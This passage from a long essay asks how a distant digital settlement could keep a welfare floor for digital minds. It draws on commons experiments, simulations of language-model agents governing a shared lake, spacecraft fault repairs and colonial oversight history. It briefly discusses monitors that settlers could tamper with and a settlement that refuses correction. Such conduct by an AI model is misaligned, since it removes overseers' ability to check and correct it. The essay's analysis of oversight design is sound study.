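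In their experiments, groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one. The shared investment paid well until the group put in too much, and then everyone's return fell. Some groups could talk, and in some, members could pay a small fee to fine another member. The table covers groups with the larger token allowance. It gives the average proportion of the greatest possible gain from the shared investment that they kept after fees and fines.

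| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain it kept |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% |
| Fine, but not talk | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 90% |

Fines without discussion reduced overuse, but members spent so much on fining each other that they ended up worse off than groups with no fines. Fines worked well once people had agreed on what they were for. But only a few groups could choose whether to have fines, and those that adopted them may have been more cooperative from the start. An earlier version of the paper, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, cites evidence from outside the laboratory that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised their own monitoring and penalties.

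In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 participants chose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Members of one group could punish and reward one another, and members of the other couldn't. After choosing, participants decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end, nearly everybody had moved there and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

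Both experiments count against the premise that only home can stop a harm. People who had no outside authority telling them what to do restrained each other, and many came to prefer a system that could punish them. But enforcement still came from outside the group, because the experimenters' software collected every fine and nobody could refuse to pay or hit the person who had imposed it. A settlement would have to enforce penalties itself, perhaps with monitors that carry them out automatically.

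The participants also had a personal reason to punish, because overuse cost them money. People would not have the same reason to stop a neighbour from tormenting a mind they have never met and whose cheap labour they may enjoy.

### Societies of AI agents

Experiments on AI agents may be a closer match for digital settlers, though today's agents are nothing like a whole digital society. The usual starting point is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Several copies of a language model share a resource, such as a lake of fish, for up to 12 rounds and talk between harvests. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, what remains after each harvest doubles up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below five.

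Five agents can therefore take ten units each forever. If each takes 11, the stock at the start of successive rounds falls from 100 to 90, 70 and 30, so in the fourth round there aren't enough fish for everyone to take 11. An agent has to think several rounds ahead to foresee the shortage.

In the original tests, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting, according to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). Those models are now old, and later researchers have mostly changed the rules. *Theory of Scene* removes the conversation between rounds. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, let the agents elect a leader, who can steer the discussion but can't dictate anyone's catch. *Bosses, Kings,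 and the Commons* gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool, which is closer to the position of someone who owns the computers that others live on.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write their own laws. Each agent needs seven units a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After a harvest, an agent can propose a law as a short computer program. Software tests the program and shows the voters what it would do. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, fine members, share out savings or expel a member permanently.

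Rehm ran eight models from four companies, five times each, in three lakes. The first had plenty of fish for everybody. The second shrank until its total supply over the game only just matched what five agents needed. The third shrank until it could support only four. Rehm counted a run as a success if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled members.

| Rules | Plenty | Barely enough | Too little |
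|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 75% | 5% | 2.5% |
| One agent can enact laws alone | not tested | not tested | 15% |
| Majority vote, with more time to reason | not tested | not tested | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | not tested | not tested | 27.5% |

With plenty of fish, self-government raised successes from 21 to 30 out of 40. The improvement may be real, but it is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. Five of the eight models did better with laws and one, Mistral Small 4, did worse. When fish were scarce, hardly any group succeeded under plain majority rule. None of the eight was among the strongest models available by the end of 2026, so stronger ones might do better, particularly since extra reasoning helped.

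#### Voting on who must go

In the poorest lake, a group without savings could avoid starvation only by expelling someone. The agents often wrote laws to do this and then voted them down. Across the three lakes, laws whose preview named a victim passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35% for limits on catches.

Rehm then varied when one expulsion law would take effect. The law received 8% of votes in favour when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in explaining their votes, so they had not simply overlooked it. Anonymity was not the main reason either, since hiding the agent's name in an immediate expulsion raised approval only from 9% to 15% in a follow-up.

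A vote for a future expulsion may be partly reasonable, since the crisis may never come. But the result is worrying for a welfare floor, because a settlement's assembly would vote on exceptions for emergencies or on how to treat kinds of workers that nobody had built yet, and seldom on whether to torture a particular mind that day. If the voters resembled Rehm's agents, they might approve harms in advance that they would refuse to inflict when the time came.

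A procedural rule protected potential victims better than an appeal to their interests. Telling voters that expulsion required a documented offence, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided, cut support for expelling a fellow agent by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the victim would die cut support by only 10 points. Anyone drafting minimum protections for minds like these should therefore perhaps specify what must happen before anyone may harm or pause a mind, as well as saying that suffering is bad.

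The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves was even easier to change. In the poorest lake, agents accepted their own expulsion in 91% of votes after a sentence about duty to the community, and in 2.5% after one about self-interest. If a digital worker's consent to a miserable job can depend that much on one sentence, a settlement shouldn't treat consent as proof that the job is acceptable. However, these were role-playing language models with nothing real at stake, and minds that had lived for centuries might be much harder to persuade.

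The treasury worked differently from the other remedies, because agents with 100 units in reserve almost stopped proposing expulsions and shared out the savings instead. Ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, whereas every group that succeeded through extra reasoning had expelled somebody. Home can't send food or power to Proxima in an emergency, but it can give the settlers large reserves before they leave, which may do more to prevent cruelty than adding another clause to the code.

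### Victims who have no vote

In all of these self-governing groups, the people or agents at risk could vote, punish or at least complain. A mind run as a subroutine may have to depend on others giving something up to protect it.

People sometimes give up their own money to punish someone who treats a stranger unfairly. In *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) had one player divide money with another who had no say in the matter. A third player, whose earnings the division did not affect, could pay to have the first one fined. Nearly two-thirds of these bystanders paid to punish unfair divisions. This gives some reason to hope that settlers will stand up for strangers, although the stranger in the experiment was another human being and everybody could see exactly how much she had lost.

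*Morals and Markets* (2013), by Falk and Szech, found that people were more willing to let a mouse die for money when they bargained with someone else than when they decided alone. Participants deciding alone could take ten euros and let a healthy young mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. About 46% took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed. In the market version, a seller was given charge of a mouse and could bargain with a buyer, and the mouse died if they made a deal. About 72% of sellers agreed to a price of ten euros or less. Both traders gained from the deal and the mouse had no say in it, which is roughly how a market in the labour of suffering digital workers would operate. However, participants could not vote for a ban, and some people who would sell a mouse might still support a law against selling mice.

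Neither experiment tests whether a group will keep a rule that makes its members give up resources for outsiders over many rounds, when it could repeal the rule at any time. Researchers could test this with little extra work by adding a sixth agent to Rehm's lake, one that needs seven units a round but can't fish, speak or vote. In the rich lake, feeding all six would take 42 of the 50 units that the agents can safely harvest, leaving eight to spare. The experimenters could then shrink the lake, add an inspector or assign one voter to speak for the sixth agent, and see how long the voters kept feeding it.

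## What spacecraft operations show

Spacecraft are the only machines that people have operated for years with long signal delays. Their records show which faults people repaired from Earth, which ones the spacecraft handled alone, and how much the designers had foreseen. The most distant is Voyager 1, which NASA designed to last five years and launched in 1977.

### Four faults on Voyager 1

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, although it still received commands and otherwise seemed to be working normally. In March 2024, engineers sent it a "poke" command, which made one of its three computers send back a copy of its memory. About 3% of that memory was corrupted because a single chip had failed, according to Universe Today. The chip had stored part of the software that packages measurements for transmission to Earth.

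The engineers could not replace the chip, so they moved the software to other parts of the memory. No single part had room for all of it, according to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission. The engineers therefore split the code into sections, stored them in different places and corrected every reference to the old locations. They sent the first sections on 18 April and learned two days later that the change had worked. A command on 19 May brought back two of the four science instruments, and the other two were working by mid-June, according to JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024).

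The whole repair took seven months, and each exchange of signals took 45 hours. The repair needed at least four exchanges in sequence: the poke, the first move of code, the command in May and the extra work on the last two instruments. For a spacecraft near Proxima, four exchanges would take 34 years.

In October 2024, Voyager 1's own safety software caused Earth to lose its signal. The software, called fault protection, puts the spacecraft into a stable state and pauses normal work when something seems wrong. Engineers ordered the spacecraft to turn on a heater, and for some reason this set off the fault protection even though there should have been enough power. To save energy, the software slowed the transmission of data. This also changed the radio signal, so antennas on Earth that were set to receive the usual signal didn't detect it. NASA engineers guessed what had happened and found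 the signal the same day. The fault protection then turned off the main transmitter, leaving the spacecraft with a weaker one that it hadn't used since 1981. Engineers switched the main transmitter back on, and science data was arriving again by mid-November, according to The Debrief.

JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) describes the next silence. Antennas failed to find the spacecraft on 18 and 19 October 2026, but its signal returned on the 20th, before anyone had sent a command to fix it. Fault protection had replaced one group of thrusters with their backups, though engineers don't yet know why contact was lost. They could hardly have restored it sooner, because a command sent on the 18th would have arrived on the 19th, and they would have seen the result on the 20th.

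On 14 November 2026, exactly three years after the first of these faults, Voyager 1's data stopped again. An antenna in Australia picked up only the carrier, the radio wave on which the data normally travels. Four days later the spacecraft passed one light-day from Earth, so every exchange now takes at least two days. "We can't do anything fast," the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, said at an event that Foust (2026) describes in *Light-day journey*. She said the symptom resembled the one in 2023 and was confident the data would return.

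The cause is still unknown. Engineers are checking for a link with the October silence, but NASA had nothing new to report on 27 November (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). On 3 December the Boston Globe quoted a NASA spokesperson who expected the diagnosis to take "weeks or longer" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Holding Their Breath*).

Engineers can learn something from a carrier signal even when it contains no data. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) explains that the transmitter must be working and the antenna must still point at Earth, so the computer that aims the antenna must be working too. The carrier and the calculated path were enough for engineers to confirm that Voyager 1 had passed one light-day. A settlement near Proxima could also send a strong signal for decades. From the signal alone,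 people at home would know that the settlement had power and a working antenna, but not how anyone there was being treated.

### The error on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA handed control of a probe called Deep Space 1 to an AI program, Remote Agent. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but Remote Agent received goals, made its own plans, carried them out and checked for faults. In one exercise, described in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999), controllers simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. Remote Agent was supposed to detect that it couldn't turn the camera off and replace its plan with one that left the camera running. If it couldn't solve a problem, it would wait for help from Earth, according to JPL.

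Remote Agent took over on the morning of 17 May. About 20 hours later it failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule, as SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The rest of the spacecraft was working normally.

Researchers had found the same kind of error in the program two years before. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they checked part of the code in 1997 with a model checker, a tool that explores every order in which simultaneous tasks can take their turns. It took them 12 person-weeks to turn about 3,000 lines of code into a simplified 500-line model. The tool then needed at most 20 seconds for a typical run. They found five errors, including this one:

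1. A monitoring task looks for new events and finds none.
2. It decides to sleep until an event wakes it.
3. An event arrives before it has gone to sleep.
4. It goes to sleep anyway and misses the event.

The fix is to prevent any other task from running between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues recommended this for the code they examined, but another part of the program had the same gap and failed in space. After the flight, the same researchers looked for the cause without contacting the people debugging the spacecraft, and quickly found the error with a newer version of their approach.

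The deadlock had never occurred in ordinary testing, though the program had run for more than 300 hours on JPL's test system. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one per 100 hours, and at that rate the chance of a failure in the first 20 hours is still 18%. More testing would have been difficult, because the most realistic test machines ran no faster than the spacecraft. Nayak and colleagues managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

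The team on Earth found the cause within a day and wrote a correction. Mission managers decided not to send it, because the team had hardly tested it and the same coincidence of timing was very unlikely to recur. Remote Agent ran again that Friday with the error still in place and completed the remaining 30% of its objectives. The managers could accept this risk partly because a single command, from Earth or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would have disabled Remote Agent completely. Nayak and colleagues say this kind of control was important in persuading the mission team to allow the experiment.

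The deadlock is a weaker argument against certification than it first appears. The model checker worked on the code it covered, which suggests it should have been used on all of the code. AI systems could now do most of the modelling that took 12 person-weeks. But a computer still can't check a ban on intense suffering exactly, as it can check that no two tasks will wait for each other forever.

### Mars Pathfinder's restarts

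Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its computer began restarting itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, later explained the cause. An urgent task that managed the spacecraft's internal data link sometimes needed a resource that a less urgent weather task was using. The wait was usually short, but occasionally medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task and prolonged it. Another task detected the delay, treated it as a serious fault and restarted the computer.

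The restarts were a fairly good fallback. They preserved the data Pathfinder had already collected, and it lost only the rest of the day's work. But they did not fix the cause, so the computer kept restarting.

Engineers ran a copy of the spacecraft's systems on Earth until it failed in the same way. They then changed a software setting so that a task holding a resource would temporarily inherit the priority of a more urgent task waiting for it. They could make the change from Earth because they had left debugging tools in the flight software. Reeves's team had also seen unexplained restarts before the landing but could not reproduce them.

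### What a Mars rover decides for itself

The signal delay between Earth and Mars is too long for people to steer a rover by remote control, but short enough for them to send daily instructions. They usually send a plan for one or more Martian days, and the rover works out the details.

| Activity | What people on Earth decide | What the Perseverance rover decides |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | The landing area, and a map of its hazards | When to open the parachute, and the exact place to touch down |
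| Driving | The destination and areas to avoid | The path around rocks, and when to stop |
| Science | The questions, and most of the targets | Some of the rocks to examine with its laser |
| Schedule | The activities and their priorities | Some start times, depending on the energy available |

Controllers on Earth can help a spacecraft least during landing. When Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021, its signals took over 11 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so the rover was already on the ground when controllers heard that it had entered the atmosphere. Perseverance also did most of its own driving, using its self-driving software for about 88% of the distance it covered in its first Martian year.

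Planners on Earth have begun to use AI as well. In December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's Claude choose the route points for two of Perseverance's drives, a job human planners usually do from images of the ground. Engineers checked the plans in a simulation before sending them, and the rover still found its own way between the points.

All of this autonomy concerns how to achieve a goal. People on Earth set the rover's goals and can change them the next morning. Settlers near Proxima would also have to choose their own goals, and rovers provide no evidence about whether the settlers would choose well.

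### Repairs that nobody planned

The strongest lesson from these missions is that designs approved at launch still needed changes in flight. Engineers scattered a program around damaged memory on Voyager and changed the priority of a weather task on Pathfinder after it reached Mars, neither of which the designers had planned. Voyager's engineers improvised again in September 2026, when they simultaneously switched from three devices to others that use less power but still keep the spacecraft warm enough. Without that change, they would have had to turn off another science instrument as early as summer 2027.

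Someone who favours one-time certification could reply that Voyager 1 has been a success by that standard, since its designers promised five years and it has lasted 49. Blaming them for faults that appeared four decades after the promise ended is unreasonable, and people who wanted a settlement to last for centuries would design it very differently. Voyager has no way to make replacement parts, but they could send factories to do so.

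Wear can explain Voyager's broken chip, but it had nothing to do with the failures of Remote Agent after 20 hours and Pathfinder after a few days. In both cases, the software met a combination of timings that its testers hadn't produced or hadn't managed to reproduce. A settlement of many interacting minds would produce far more combinations of timings than either system did.

The repairs also depended on what the designers had built in. Engineers could rewrite the memory of Voyager's computer, the spacecraft had backup thrusters, and Pathfinder carried its debugging tools to Mars. So people at home could certify before departure that a settlement has the means to diagnose and repair itself, without predicting every fault. But the access needed for repairs would also let a settler tamper with a monitor.

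None of these repairs shows that repairs must come from home. Engineers repaired Voyager from Earth because they, the old documents and the test equipment are there. A settlement could take all of these with it. An engineer near Voyager could have exchanged four messages with its broken computer in under a second, but would still have needed time to find the fault and rewrite the code.

Distant repairers can also cause faults, as the heater command of October 2024 did. In July 2023, controllers accidentally sent Voyager 2, the twin of Voyager 1, commands that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. They reached it in early August with an unusually powerful transmission. If that had failed, the spacecraft would have turned its antenna back in mid-October, because its engineers had programmed it to reset its direction several times a year. A settlement's monitors could similarly return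 to a trusted state periodically without an order from home, provided that the settlers could not change what counts as trusted.

### When waiting is not safe

Safe mode is the stable state that fault protection puts a spacecraft into. The spacecraft typically turns off whatever it doesn't need, keeps its power and temperature steady, tries to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and waits for instructions. This policy is sensible when a probe loses only observations while it waits and its engineers will probably answer within days.

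Even a probe near Proxima would lose valuable power while it waited for a reply from Earth. Voyager 1 loses about four watts of electrical power a year, so it would lose 34 watts in the eight and a half years that one exchange takes, and engineers have worked hard to save far less. A settlement could have a steadier source of power, but its inhabitants could lose more than the observations a probe would miss. A safe mode that kept the air, heat and computers running might keep every mind alive while a cruel owner went on hurting some of them. Halting the minds would stop the cruelty, but a pause of at least eight and a half years would itself do serious harm.

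Safe mode can even destroy a spacecraft. NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006. Five months earlier, controllers had sent it an update with a mistake in a memory address. The mistake eventually caused the spacecraft to register part of its solar panels as jammed and turn to a supposedly safe position in which the Sun heated one of its batteries. Its software wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. NASA's investigators concluded that both batteries had probably run out within about 12 hours. The spacecraft's antenna was pointing the wrong way, so it could not send a warning in time, even though Earth was only minutes away by radio.

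The thruster swap of October 2026 is a better model for a settlement than safe mode alone. A backup took over, and contact returned without anyone on Earth having to understand the fault first. A settlement could similarly have a second court or monitor that can take over while the settlers investigate what went wrong with the first. Somebody would eventually need to repair or replace these backups, since a spacecraft can switch to its last set of thrusters only once.

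### Survivors and obedient machines

The record of old spacecraft is biased because it excludes missions that failed early. Suppose that engineers can repair 80% of serious faults and that each mission meets ten of them. Only about 11% of missions would survive all ten, but every survivor would have a perfect repair record. Anyone who studied only the survivors would greatly overestimate how well repair works. Voyager's team has been skilful, but also lucky that no fault so far has permanently broken both the antenna's aim and the means of correcting it. Foust reports one fault that might do so, a disintegrating fuel-tank diaphragm that could shed fragments and block the thrusters.

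People at home therefore can't use a count of these cases to estimate the probability that a settlement's repairs will work. The failures are more useful, because one clear case can show that a method isn't enough. Mars Global Surveyor shows that a fallback can cause the loss of the spacecraft it was meant to protect, however many others safe mode has saved.

Spacecraft such as Voyager 1 also have no values that could drift. Voyager 1 carries out a valid command if its equipment works, and it has no motive to hide a fault or stay as it is. When its data stops, everyone agrees that something is wrong. But a settlement that had stopped caring about its digital workers might keep sending perfect data, regard its treatment of them as an improvement and refuse to let anyone correct it.

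## What the history of rule by letter shows

Captains, merchants and governors who acted for someone across an ocean often had several reasons to disobey, whereas a spacecraft has none. The people who sent them waited weeks or months to learn what they had done. Each organisation in the table relied on a different safeguard.

| Case | Usual wait for a reply | Main safeguard | Whose interests it served |
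|---|---|---|---|
| British Navy under sail | Weeks to many months | Rules and incentives fixed in advance | The government's |
| Hudson's Bay Company | About a year | Selection, contracts and controls | The shareholders' |
| East India Company | A year or more | Private trade and the threat of dismissal | The shareholders' |
| Maghribi traders | Weeks to months | Reputation | The merchants' own |
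| Spain's New Laws of 1542 | A year or so | Commands from home | Indigenous Americans' |
| Protectors of Slaves | Two to four months | Officials living in the colony | Enslaved people's |

Only the New Laws and the Protectors were meant to help people whom the distant agents were exploiting, which is also the purpose of a welfare floor. The navy, the companies and the merchants were protecting their own interests, and they were generally more successful.

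### Captains whom nobody could watch

A British captain who didn't want to fight an enemy could sail away and blame the wind, and the Admiralty in London would struggle to prove him wrong. The economist Douglas Allen argues in *The British Navy Rules* (2002) that between 1670 and 1827 the navy gave captains a lot to lose from this kind of cowardice and made it hard to hide.

Fighting could make a captain rich. For most of the eighteenth century he kept a quarter of the value of any enemy ship he captured, or three-eighths if he wasn't serving under an admiral. With prize money alone, captains would have chased merchant ships instead of warships, so the Articles of War threatened death for any officer who failed to do his utmost against the enemy. The navy shot Admiral John Byng under that rule in 1757, after he failed to relieve a British garrison on Minorca. For a lesser failure, a captain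 could lose his command. He then lived ashore on half pay, and the navy could easily replace him because it had more captains than ships.

Other practices produced evidence of how captains behaved. Lieutenants and sailing masters kept their own logs, which the Admiralty could compare with the captain's. Fleets fought in a line, where each captain could see whether his neighbours held their places. British admirals also liked to attack from upwind, even though a ship there leaned towards the enemy and sometimes had to close its lowest gunports. Allen argues that they did so because a ship in that position can't easily drop out of the fight.

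Once ships had steam engines, captains could no longer blame the wind for their failures. Superiors could then judge a captain's decisions much better, and Allen links that change to the decline of the old system of harsh penalties and huge rewards. If he is right, the penalties and rewards were a substitute for observation. A settlement could record far more about its officials than any sailing navy could, but only an overseer living there could use the records in time.

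In single-ship actions during the Seven Years' War, the navy's enemies suffered about seven casualties for every British one. But Britain also had more ships, more money and more experienced crews, so the rules may deserve only part of the credit. In a reply to *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Allen answered the charge that his theory was a just-so story. He said it also explains why privateers, privately owned warships that hunted for prizes, did without these rules, and why naval officers couldn't buy promotion as army officers could. Those are real tests of the theory, though historians already knew both facts when he proposed it.

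Captains also expected to come home, where they could collect a fortune or face a court martial, but settlers near Proxima won't expect to return. The Royal Navy did much worse at protecting its sailors. From 1731 its regulations forbade a captain to order more than a dozen lashes without a court martial, but captains often ignored the limit, and they earned no prize money for obeying it.

### Two companies with opposite methods

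The Hudson's Bay Company traded furs in what is now Canada. Its royal charter of 1670 gave it the sole right to trade in and colonise all the land that drains into Hudson Bay, according to a University of Oxford case study. Supply ships came about once a year, when the ice allowed, so if a manager cheated in the autumn, London could not react until the following summer.

Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, argue that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the danger of long delays in communication and reduced it through employment contracts, controls and the kind of society it created at its trading posts. Historians had previously thought that such delays left chartered companies helpless. As Stephen (2009) describes in *Covenant Servants*, the company hired its men almost entirely in Britain, and it came to rely heavily on recruits from the Orkney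 Islands. Its head office in London also set official prices for trade with Indigenous hunters. Managers usually got better terms for the company than these prices and had to enter the surplus in their accounts, which the head office could check against the furs that arrived.

The Royal African Company received its charter two years later and had a serious problem with its agents, who could easily trade for themselves. Geography probably explains part of the difference. An agent on the African coast could sell to any passing ship, but almost everything that left Hudson Bay went out on the Hudson's Bay Company's own ships. Home might get a similar advantage if every message and ship from a settlement had to pass through one guarded port. That would help prevent smuggling but do little to prevent cruelty, because a mind could be tortured without ever leaving the settlement.

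The English East India Company let its employees in Asia trade on their own account, using its ships, warehouses and connections. A junior clerk in the early eighteenth century earned only about £5 a year from the company, but might hope to come home wealthy. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the contracts work, and that salaries and the bonds recruits posted before sailing did little.

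Clerks feared dismissal because it also ended their private trade. Under the deterrence formula given earlier, a clerk who discounts the future by 10% a year and expects a letter of dismissal 18 months after an offence will stay honest unless cheating pays more than seven times as much as loyal service. If the letter takes eight and a half years, that threshold falls to 1.75 times.

The arrangements that kept clerks loyal to shareholders gave them no reason to treat anyone else well. After the company won control of Bengal in 1757, its men used their new power to enrich themselves, and the company went on collecting land tax through a famine in 1770 that killed millions of people. Parliament's most famous attempt to punish misrule in India was the impeachment of Warren Hastings, a former governor-general. His trial began in 1788, three years after he had come home, and ended in acquittal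 in 1795, by which time even a conviction would have been too late to help anyone he had wronged.

### Merchants who relied on reputation

Some traders seem to have managed without a head office. The Maghribis were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survive because a synagogue in old Cairo kept its discarded papers in a storeroom. A merchant in Egypt might send cloth to an agent in Sicily and have no way of knowing what price it had really fetched.

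Avner Greif, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), argued that the Maghribis solved this by hiring one another as agents, sharing news about conduct, and refusing to deal with anyone who had cheated one of them. His best-known example is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom the merchants accused of embezzlement around 1055. Abun complained in a letter that people as far away as Sicily had cut him off, and the merchants resumed business with him only after he had compensated his victim.

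In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reread the evidence and found merchants taking disputes to court and working with outsiders. They thought the letters gave little support for a collective boycott. Greif replied the same year that many of their court cases did not concern trade, and that the law played only a marginal part in controlling overseas agents. The dispute matters for a settlement's design because Greif's view implies that scattered traders can police one another with little more than letters, while on Edwards and Ogilvie's view reputation worked because there were also courts in the ports.

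In both accounts, the injured party was a merchant who could write letters and take his business elsewhere, and nobody boycotted an agent for mistreating a porter.

### The New Laws in Peru

Spain gave many of its conquerors in the Americas an encomienda, the right to tribute and often forced labour from an Indigenous community. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas and others reported the resulting killing and overwork to Spain, and in 1542 King Charles issued the New Laws. They banned further enslavement of Indigenous people and immediately took encomiendas away from officials and clergy. They also prohibited new grants, so that the remaining encomiendas would pass to the Crown as their holders died. In Peru, anyone to blame for the recent civil wars among the conquerors was to lose his encomienda immediately, which could mean almost every holder.

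Blasco Núñez Vela arrived in 1544 as Peru's first viceroy and insisted on enforcing the laws without delay. The settlers rallied behind Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother had led the conquest. The royal judges who had come out with the viceroy arrested him and put him on a ship to Spain. He escaped and raised an army, and Pizarro's men killed him in battle in January 1546. Charles had already given way in October 1545, when he repealed the clause that ended encomiendas on the holder's death.

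The Crown won Peru back within four years, but it did so by giving up much of the protection that had started the war. It sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with no army but with full authority to issue pardons, make grants and sign documents in the king's name. Gasca won over the rebel fleet at Panama, spread the news of the repeal and gathered enough supporters to capture and execute Pizarro in April 1548. He then shared out encomiendas among the men who had helped him.

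There was no revolt in Mexico, where the official who brought the laws agreed with the viceroy to suspend the most hated clauses while the settlers appealed. The ban on enslavement remained law everywhere. In Central America it began to have real effect after 1548, when a new chief judge, Alonso López de Cerrato, freed large numbers of enslaved people over the settlers' furious protests. All of these officials carried the same text, but the results depended heavily on who they were and how much resistance they would face.

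#### To obey but not comply

The suspension in Mexico followed an old Castilian practice. An official who received an unwelcome decree could declare "I obey but do not comply". He acknowledged the king's authority, sometimes by kissing the document and holding it above his head, and then delayed carrying it out while he explained to the king why it was unjust or mistaken. John Leddy Phelan, in *Authority and Flexibility in the Spanish Imperial Bureaucracy* (1960), saw this as a sensible way to run an empire whose capital was often badly informed. It let local officials block foolish orders without rebelling.

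The same formula also let officials block humane orders. An official near Proxima who used it would gain eight and a half years with each appeal, so three appeals would take up a quarter of a century. Home could reduce the damage by ruling in advance that an order protecting someone stays in force while the appeal is travelling, but an official willing to ignore the order may ignore that rule as well.

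Spain also had a local check on its officials. When an official's term ended, a judge held a public inquiry called a residencia, where anyone could bring complaints against the official. The judge was often the official's successor, who might be a rival or might hope for gentle treatment when his own term ended.

### The Protectors of Slaves

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 but allowed slavery to continue until 1834. In between, the government tried to make slavery less cruel, a policy known as amelioration, and appointed resident officials to see that owners obeyed the new rules. *Protecting Slaves and Aborigines* traces the idea to Spanish, Dutch and French law. Trinidad received its Protector of Slaves in 1824 and Berbice, later part of British Guiana, in 1826. These men resemble the proposed nightwatchman more closely than any other figures in this history, because they lived among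 the people they guarded, applied a code written largely elsewhere and had the backing of a great power.

The Council of Government of Berbice's *An Ordinance for Promoting the Religious Instruction* (1826) gave the Protector considerable authority on paper. He could question people on oath, use a magistrate's powers over the enslaved population anywhere in the colony, and sue on behalf of enslaved people who claimed their freedom or their property. He lost his post and salary if he acquired a plantation or anyone enslaved on one. The ordinance forbade whips in the fields and any flogging of women. It limited the flogging of men to 25 lashes and required that it take place after the day of the offence, in front of a free witness or six enslaved ones.

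Managers also had to write down every punishment within 48 hours and swear twice a year that the book was accurate. This was an early attempt at a tamper-proof log, but managers could still falsify it. The fine for flogging a woman was 1,400 guilders, and the fine for leaving out an entry was 300. A manager who recorded an illegal flogging was therefore confessing to the larger offence. If he left it out, he risked both fines, but only if somebody exposed him. His expected fine was therefore lower if he left it out, unless he thought the chance of exposure was above 82%.

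The district magistrates served as assistant protectors, and the ban on owning plantations did not apply to them. The ordinance set out how magistrates who owned estates were to submit their own punishment books. An enslaved person who couldn't reach the capital might therefore have to bring a complaint about a planter to a magistrate who was also a planter.

#### What happened to the complaints

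McMillan (2023), in *They are ultimately to feel the benefit of change*, studied 142 complaints about health and related matters from Trinidad and British Guiana. Protectors dismissed 107 of them and acted against the enslaver in 21 (15%), usually by imposing a fine of around £10. The other 14 have no recorded outcome. These cases may not be typical, because McMillan chose them for their subject. But Akinkunmi (2022), in *They were laid down and flogged, their coats are stained with blood*, also finds that officials overwhelmingly sided with owners and managers.

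Complaining was dangerous, and the journey to complain could undermine the complaint. In 1833 a man named Hope travelled more than 70 miles to tell the Protector in Berbice that his manager had locked him up for failing to finish his work while he was ill. A doctor had declared Hope fit, and the Protector added that anyone who could walk so far could certainly work. The year before, the same Protector had turned away Allee, the mother of a six-month-old baby, because she had come without her owner's written permission to travel.

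Some complainants did win. A field worker named Eve accused a man named King of stealing her chicken, and their estate's manager made him give her four of his own. King complained, and the Protector ruled that he should get them back. Burnard (2018) finds that the Fiscal, an older law officer in Berbice who also heard complaints, gave enslaved women a voice they had in few other places. The results also depended on the official. In neighboring Demerara, one Protector dismissed complaints without visiting the plantation, while his successor was quicker to impose fines.

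Even a successful complaint could leave the real harm unaddressed. In October 1829 five women in Demerara told the Protector that their manager had punished them for four days because they refused to go on carrying crushed sugar cane, work that lasted from three in the morning until nine at night. Akinkunmi reports that the Protector fined the manager 1,000 guilders for inflicting two punishments on the same day, but did not penalise him for the workload. Once the law stopped managers from whipping women, the managers relied more on the stocks and on solitary confinement in a dark room. A welfare monitor that detects only certain kinds of cruelty could likewise push operators towards other kinds.

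Planters had no personal stake in punishing one another, unlike the players who fined each other in laboratory games. Friends and bystanders rarely complained either; in two groups of cases that McMillan counted, only three of 115 complaints came from someone other than the victim. A system that relies on victims to complain would do very little for a digital mind that can't do so.

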